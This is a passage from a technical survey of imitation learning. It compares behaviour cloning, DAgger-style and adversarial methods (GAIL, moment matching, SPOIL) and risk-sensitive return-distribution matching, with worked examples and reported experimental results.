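Like the 0-1 loss, regret is hard to minimise by gradient descent, because a slight change in the predictions usually doesn't change the chosen route. Gawas and colleagues describe SPO+, a convex surrogate that avoids this problem when the unknown quantities are coefficients of a linear cost. If the predictions affect the constraints, the chosen plan may be impossible to carry out, so the loss also needs a penalty for infeasible plans.

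The information available to the expert also affects how well a policy learns from it. In a patient-assignment problem, Gawas and colleagues found that policies learned better from an expert that planned for several possible futures than from one that was given the actual future. An expert given the future arrivals can make decisions that a learner without that information would have no basis for making.

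### When is direct reinforcement learning simpler?

A designer who can run the policy and observe success could skip imitation weights and train on the task cost directly. SCRIM already uses reinforcement learning to make a policy fail, so Ciftci and colleagues tried using the same number of interactions for residual reinforcement learning, which trains a small correction to the cloned policy. On cube stacking, the corrected policy never succeeded, while SCRIM's succeeded in 85% of rollouts. Residual learning needed 7.5 times as much interaction to match SCRIM there, but it did better on the hammering task, with a success rate of 79% to SCRIM's 74%. Ciftci and colleagues expected failures to be easier to find than improvements, and this held for three of their four simulated tasks.

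Direct learning is the simpler choice when ordinary exploration often leads to success. In one of Bonetta and colleagues' navigation tasks, reinforcement learning alone scored 0.945, while the version with teacher advice scored 0.688. But in three other tasks, reinforcement learning alone scored close to zero after five million steps, while the same learner with reliable advice came close to the maximum.

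Recorded costs can also make reinforcement learning worthwhile without new rollouts. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022) analyses tasks where only a few states, such as narrow doorways, require a particular action. In the other states, an algorithm that uses the costs can quickly find an action that is good enough, while cloning keeps trying to reproduce the expert's choices. The proof assumes that the recordings cover all states, which expert demonstrations alone often don't.

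Direct optimisation is also sensitive to errors in the learned values. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimated cost has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.15 below the true cost on average, and a policy that always picks the lowest estimate will keep favouring actions whose costs are underestimated. *VLA-Precision* (2026) reports a severe case on real robots. Its full method, which compares actions by their relative advantage and also clones human corrections, succeeded in 96.25% of runs. Success fell by 87.5 percentage points when the policy instead maximised the critic's predicted value directly.

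## Can a policy match the expert's outcomes when the task cost is unknown?

AggreVaTe requires observations of the task cost, and SCRIM requires at least a record of which runs succeed. A designer with neither may still know what the cost depends on, such as collisions and travel time, without knowing how much each one matters. The learner can then look for a policy that does about as well as the expert however those factors are weighted, even if the policy takes different actions.

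### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the per-step cost is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights:

C(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a) = w · φ(s, a).

They work with discounted rewards that depend only on the state, but the argument is the same. Let μ(π) be the list of expected feature totals over a run of policy π. Then

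J(π) = Σₜ E_π[ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ) ] = w · μ(π), and so

J(π) − J(π*) = w · (μ(π) − μ(π*)).

If the two lists of totals are equal, the gap is zero for any weights w. Otherwise, the gap is at most the length of w times the distance between the lists.

At the round pond, suppose the two features are the number of steps in the water and the number of steps taken:

| Policy | Steps in the water | Steps taken | 0-1 loss |
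|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, clockwise | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| A, anticlockwise | 0 | 100 | 1 |
| B, clockwise with one slip | 1 | 100 | 0.01 |

Policy A disagrees with the expert at every step but has the same totals, so its task cost equals the expert's for any weights. If the weights are 1 for each step in the water and 0.01 for every step taken, the task cost is 1 for both the expert and A, and 2 for B. Matching totals selects A, whereas behaviour cloning selects B.

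To find a policy with the right totals, Abbeel and Ng alternate between guessing weights and practising:

1. Choose any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights, among those with length at most 1, that make the expert better than every policy so far by the largest margin.
3. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for these weights, and calculate its totals.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is at most ε.

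Some random mixture of these policies, which draws one policy at the start of each run, then has totals within ε of the expert's. The number of demonstrations needed to guarantee this depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator experiment, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nasty" style, where the goal was to hit as many cars as possible, the researcher was colliding with a car 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. The policy matched lane choice less closely, spending 32% of the time in the middle lane compared with the researcher's 47%. Abbeel and Ng picked each policy by inspection, so it wasn't necessarily the closest available match.

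The weights found in step 2 may differ from the user's. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that matching the totals is enough for imitation but doesn't determine the weights. This is a problem only for someone who wants to know what the expert values.

### A game against every cost in a class

Swamy and colleagues extend the idea from weighted sums to any class F of functions f(s, a) that contains the true cost. The learner looks for a policy that minimises

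max over f in F of Σₜ ( E_π[ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] − E_π*[ f(sₜ, aₜ) ] ).

Because the true cost is in F, this maximum is at least J(π) − J(π*). Minimising it is a two-player game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the cost function in F under which that policy does worst relative to the expert.

The maximum is an integral probability metric, which measures the distance between two distributions by the largest difference between a function's averages under each, over all functions in a chosen class. If the class contains only height and weight, two groups of people with the same average height and weight are at distance zero, however much they differ otherwise. Such averages are called moments, so this approach is called moment matching.

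The functions can also stand for a cost-to-go, using either form of the performance difference lemma. This gives three versions of the game:

| What f stands for | Where the game compares policies | Access needed | Extra task cost at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-step cost | Learner runs against expert runs | Recordings and rollouts | εT |
| Learner's cost-to-go | Expert states | Recordings only | εT² |
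| Expert's cost-to-go | Learner states | Rollouts and an interactive expert | εuT |

Here ε is the largest average difference per step left after training, with the functions in every version scaled to a similar range. A cost-to-go can be T times as large as a per-step cost, so undoing the scaling adds a factor of T. With the expert's cost-to-go, one action can make a difference of at most u, but this bound must now hold for every cost in the class.

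The bound for per-step costs, εT, looks the best, but its ε is also the hardest to reduce. With T = 100, the policy that drives off the cliff in one run out of ten has an ε of 0.1 when the game compares per-step costs in rollouts, but only 0.001 on expert states. As a result, εT with the first value and εT² with the second both equal 10.

### Action losses as special cases

Ordinary action losses correspond to particular choices of F. In the version that uses recordings only, the learner minimises

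max over f in F of (1/T) Σₜ E_π*[ f(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − f(sₜ, π*(sₜ)) ].

Suppose both policies are deterministic. If F contains every function with values between 0 and 1, the worst f is 1 at the learner's action and 0 at the expert's wherever they differ, so the maximum is the average 0-1 loss. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of change in the action, the worst f is the distance from the expert's action, ‖a − π*(s)‖, and the maximum is the average absolute loss. These two classes correspond to the bounds for a bounded and a Lipschitz cost-to-go.

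Squared loss doesn't come from any such class, because a maximum of this kind obeys the triangle inequality and squared loss doesn't. The squared distance from action 0 to action 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2.

Behaviour cloning with 0-1 loss therefore guards against every cost-to-go function with values between 0 and 1, including some that no sensible task would produce, such as one that assigns the same cost to passing the stone on the left as to falling off the bridge. A smaller class of functions can exclude such unrealistic ones.

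Swamy and colleagues show the benefit with a simulated drone flying through a forest. The expert swerves around trees on either side, so DAgger learns the average action and flies into the first tree. Their method, DAeQuIL, also consults the expert on learner states, but it compares the policies using a collision warning and the absolute change in heading. In the earlier tree example, steering of −1 and +1 both have an absolute value of 1, while their average has an absolute value of 0. The drone therefore learns to swerve without matching the expert's direction, and it gets much further into the forest than with DAgger. The designers had to know which two quantities mattered. On a rocket-landing task with no such conflict, the two methods did about equally well.

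### Adversarial imitation

A neural network can take over the search for the worst cost. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train a network D, the discriminator, to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. They then train the policy by reinforcement learning to make this harder. The procedure looks for the policy that minimises, and the discriminator that maximises,

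E_π[ ln D(s, a) ] + E_π*[ ln(1 − D(s, a)) ] − λH(π),

where D lies between 0 and 1, and λH(π) is an optional bonus for randomness in the policy.

The policy's per-step cost is ln D(s, a). If the learner and the expert produce a state-action pair equally often, the best D is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69. If the expert produces it nine times as often, D is 0.1 and the cost is −2.3. If only the learner produces it, D approaches 1 and the cost approaches 0, the highest possible value. A car that has drifted onto the verge therefore incurs a higher cost at every step there than it would on the road, and it can learn by trial and error to steer back. With DAgger, the expert would have to supply the correct steering actions.

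Without the bonus, Ho and Ermon's objective compares the two sets of visits using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which isn't an integral probability metric. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a variant that instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the integral probability metric for functions that change by at most 1 per unit of change in the state and action.

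Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks. On most of the harder ones, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Behaviour cloning needed fewer demonstrations than their method on a task where an arm reaches for a target.

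Some of the lead may come from how the clones were trained. Each demonstration contained only about 50 state-action pairs, and training stopped when the held-out error stopped falling, which can be too early. Swamy and colleagues later trained behaviour cloning on 25 demonstrations, and it scored 2,083 against the expert's 2,154 on HalfCheetah and 2,526 against 2,585 on Ant. With fewer demonstrations, their adversarial method still did much better than cloning on HalfCheetah.

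### How large should the class be?

If the class is too small, it may not contain the real cost. In the pond example, with the number of steps as the only feature, A and B both match the expert perfectly, although B gets wet. In general, if the best weighted sum of the features differs from the real cost by at most r at each step, a policy that matches the expert's feature totals exactly can still have an extra task cost of up to 2rT, which is 2 for r = 0.01 and T = 100. Two of the methods Ho and Ermon tested were limited to weighted sums of features, and both did worse on Ant than choosing actions at random.

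If the class of costs is too large, a policy has to copy the expert to do well in the game. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case of one feature for each state-action pair, which can represent any cost. A policy can then match all the feature totals only by making the expert's choices in every state the expert visits. At the pond, B again does better than A, because B's state-action pairs differ from the expert's only around the narrow point, while all of A's differ. B would also score better with a discriminator that takes the walker's position and direction as input, but A would score better if the input were only the two features in the table.

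Large classes are also hard to use with few demonstrations. Ho and Ermon point out that most state-action pairs in a large task never appear in the demonstrations. To match exactly, a policy would have to avoid all of these pairs, including those the expert would have chosen in a longer demonstration.

Knowing whether each feature raises or lowers the cost also helps. If the weights can be positive or negative, the learner has to match the expert's totals exactly, even where the expert made mistakes. But if the designer knows that hard braking and delay are never good, the learner can improve on the expert. For example, if the expert brakes hard 4 times and arrives 10 minutes late, a policy that brakes hard 3 times and arrives 8 minutes late is better for any positive weights. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that playing against the worst cost in the class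 can produce a policy that is much better than the expert and is guaranteed to be no worse.

### Practice and data

Comparing per-step costs requires the learner to search over whole runs. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a branching tree in which every action leads to a new state. With two actions at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 possible runs, while choosing an action at each of the expert's 20 states involves only 40 options. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues note that starting practice from states the expert visits can reduce the search exponentially, at least when the learner can copy the expert.

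Ho and Ermon's method needed about as much interaction with the environment as training the experts on the true cost did. They suggest starting from a cloned policy to save time. But this interaction may remove the need for the expert's actions. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) notes that a learner with access to the environment can imitate from states alone.

The game can also be unstable. Suppose the expert passes a tree on the left in half of the runs and on the right in the rest. If the current cost penalises the right, the best policy always goes left. The next cost then penalises the left, so the policy switches to the right. In theory, either averaging over rounds or adding a bonus for randomness solves this. Swamy and colleagues still had to tune their methods carefully, and the performance of AdVIL, which uses only recordings, could collapse if training went on too long.

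Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, give a guarantee for a game that needs no practice. Their method, SPOIL, compares policies on expert states using functions that stand for the learner's cost-to-go. In each round k, it picks the function Q_k under which the current policy looks worst beside the expert in the recordings. It then shifts probability towards the actions that are cheap under Q_k:

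π_{k+1}(a | s) is proportional to π_k(a | s) · e^(−ηQ_k(s, a)),

where η sets the size of the shift. At the end, it returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

Moulin and colleagues assume that the cost-to-go of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, rather than assuming the realisable case. For an extra cost of ε, their guarantee then requires a number of demonstrations proportional to d/ε², however complicated the expert's policy is. If the cost-to-go functions belong to a known class but aren't weighted sums, the required number grows like 1/ε⁴, so halving the extra cost takes 16 times as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

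Moulin and colleagues tested this on a random task with 500 states, 1,000 actions and only 7 features. SPOIL did well both with a simple expert and with a neural network expert trained to copy the simple one. Behaviour cloning did much worse with the network expert, even though its policy class contained that expert. They designed the task to have a simple environment and a complicated policy class, and they expect behaviour cloning to do better when the environment is complicated and the policy class is simple.

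The same trade-off appears in methods that practise in the environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* finds that the number of demonstrations adversarial imitation needs depends on the size of the cost class, whereas for cloning it depends on the size of the policy class. But when the expert is deterministic and the environment is random, the adversarial method can need on the order of 1/ε² demonstrations, compared with 1/ε for cloning.

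Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, reduce the required numbers of both demonstrations and practice runs to order 1/ε, even for experts who act at random. They do this by adding two penalties to the game, one for departing from a reference policy and one for large rewards. Their ε therefore measures the gap in the penalized game, which can differ from the extra task cost. They also acknowledge that practice is not always necessary, since behaviour cloning can succeed without it.

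### Matching risk as well as the average

A policy can match the expert's average cost and still be much riskier. Suppose every run of the expert costs 1, while the learner's runs cost 0 nine times out of ten and 10 the rest of the time. Both average 1, but a user who can't tolerate a cost of 10 would accept only the expert.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, therefore try to match the whole distribution of total costs. They measure the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which here is the smallest average amount by which the costs of the learner's runs must change to match the expert's distribution. In the example, nine runs in ten must change by 1 and the tenth by 9, so the distance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. If the distance is at most ε, the average costs differ by at most ε, and the average costs over the worst fraction α of runs differ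 by at most ε/α.

A policy that uses only the current state may be unable to match this distribution. For example, suppose traffic delays a bus by one minute in half of its runs. If the bus wasn't delayed, the driver waits for a minute at the next stop, so every run takes exactly one extra minute. A policy that uses only the bus's position must wait with the same probability q whether or not there was a delay. The total extra time is then 0 minutes with probability (1 − q)/2, 1 minute with probability 1/2, and 2 minutes with probability q/2. The distance from the driver's distribution is 0.5 for every q, even though the average is correct when q = 0.5.

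Lazzati and Metelli prove that a policy can always match the expert's distribution of total cost exactly if it receives one extra input, the cost so far. To limit the number of values this input can take, they round each step's cost to a multiple of θ, which adds an error of at most Tθ over T steps.

They propose two methods. RS-BC is behaviour cloning with the extra input. RS-KT also needs to know how the world responds to actions. It estimates the distribution of totals from the demonstrations and calculates the policy that comes closest to it. On random tasks with two states, two actions and five steps, and experts who used their memory of the run, the average distances were:

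| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

Behaviour cloning and MIMIC-MD stop improving because they ignore the cost so far. When the expert also ignored it, ordinary cloning did best.

RS-KT has the advantage in large tasks because it needs on the order of T²/ε² demonstrations, regardless of the number of states. With 300 states and 10,000 demonstrations, RS-BC's distance was still 0.166. RS-KT's estimate of the expert's distribution was off by only 0.008, so the error of its policy is at most about 0.016.

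Both methods require the designer to know the per-step cost, but not how the expert weighs risk against the average. If the cost is unknown, the policy has to match the expert's distribution of total cost under every possible cost function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that on the order of |S||A|T³/ε² demonstrations are enough for this when the learner knows the environment's dynamics, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The proof assumes that the learner can solve an optimisation problem for which they don't yet have a practical algorithm.
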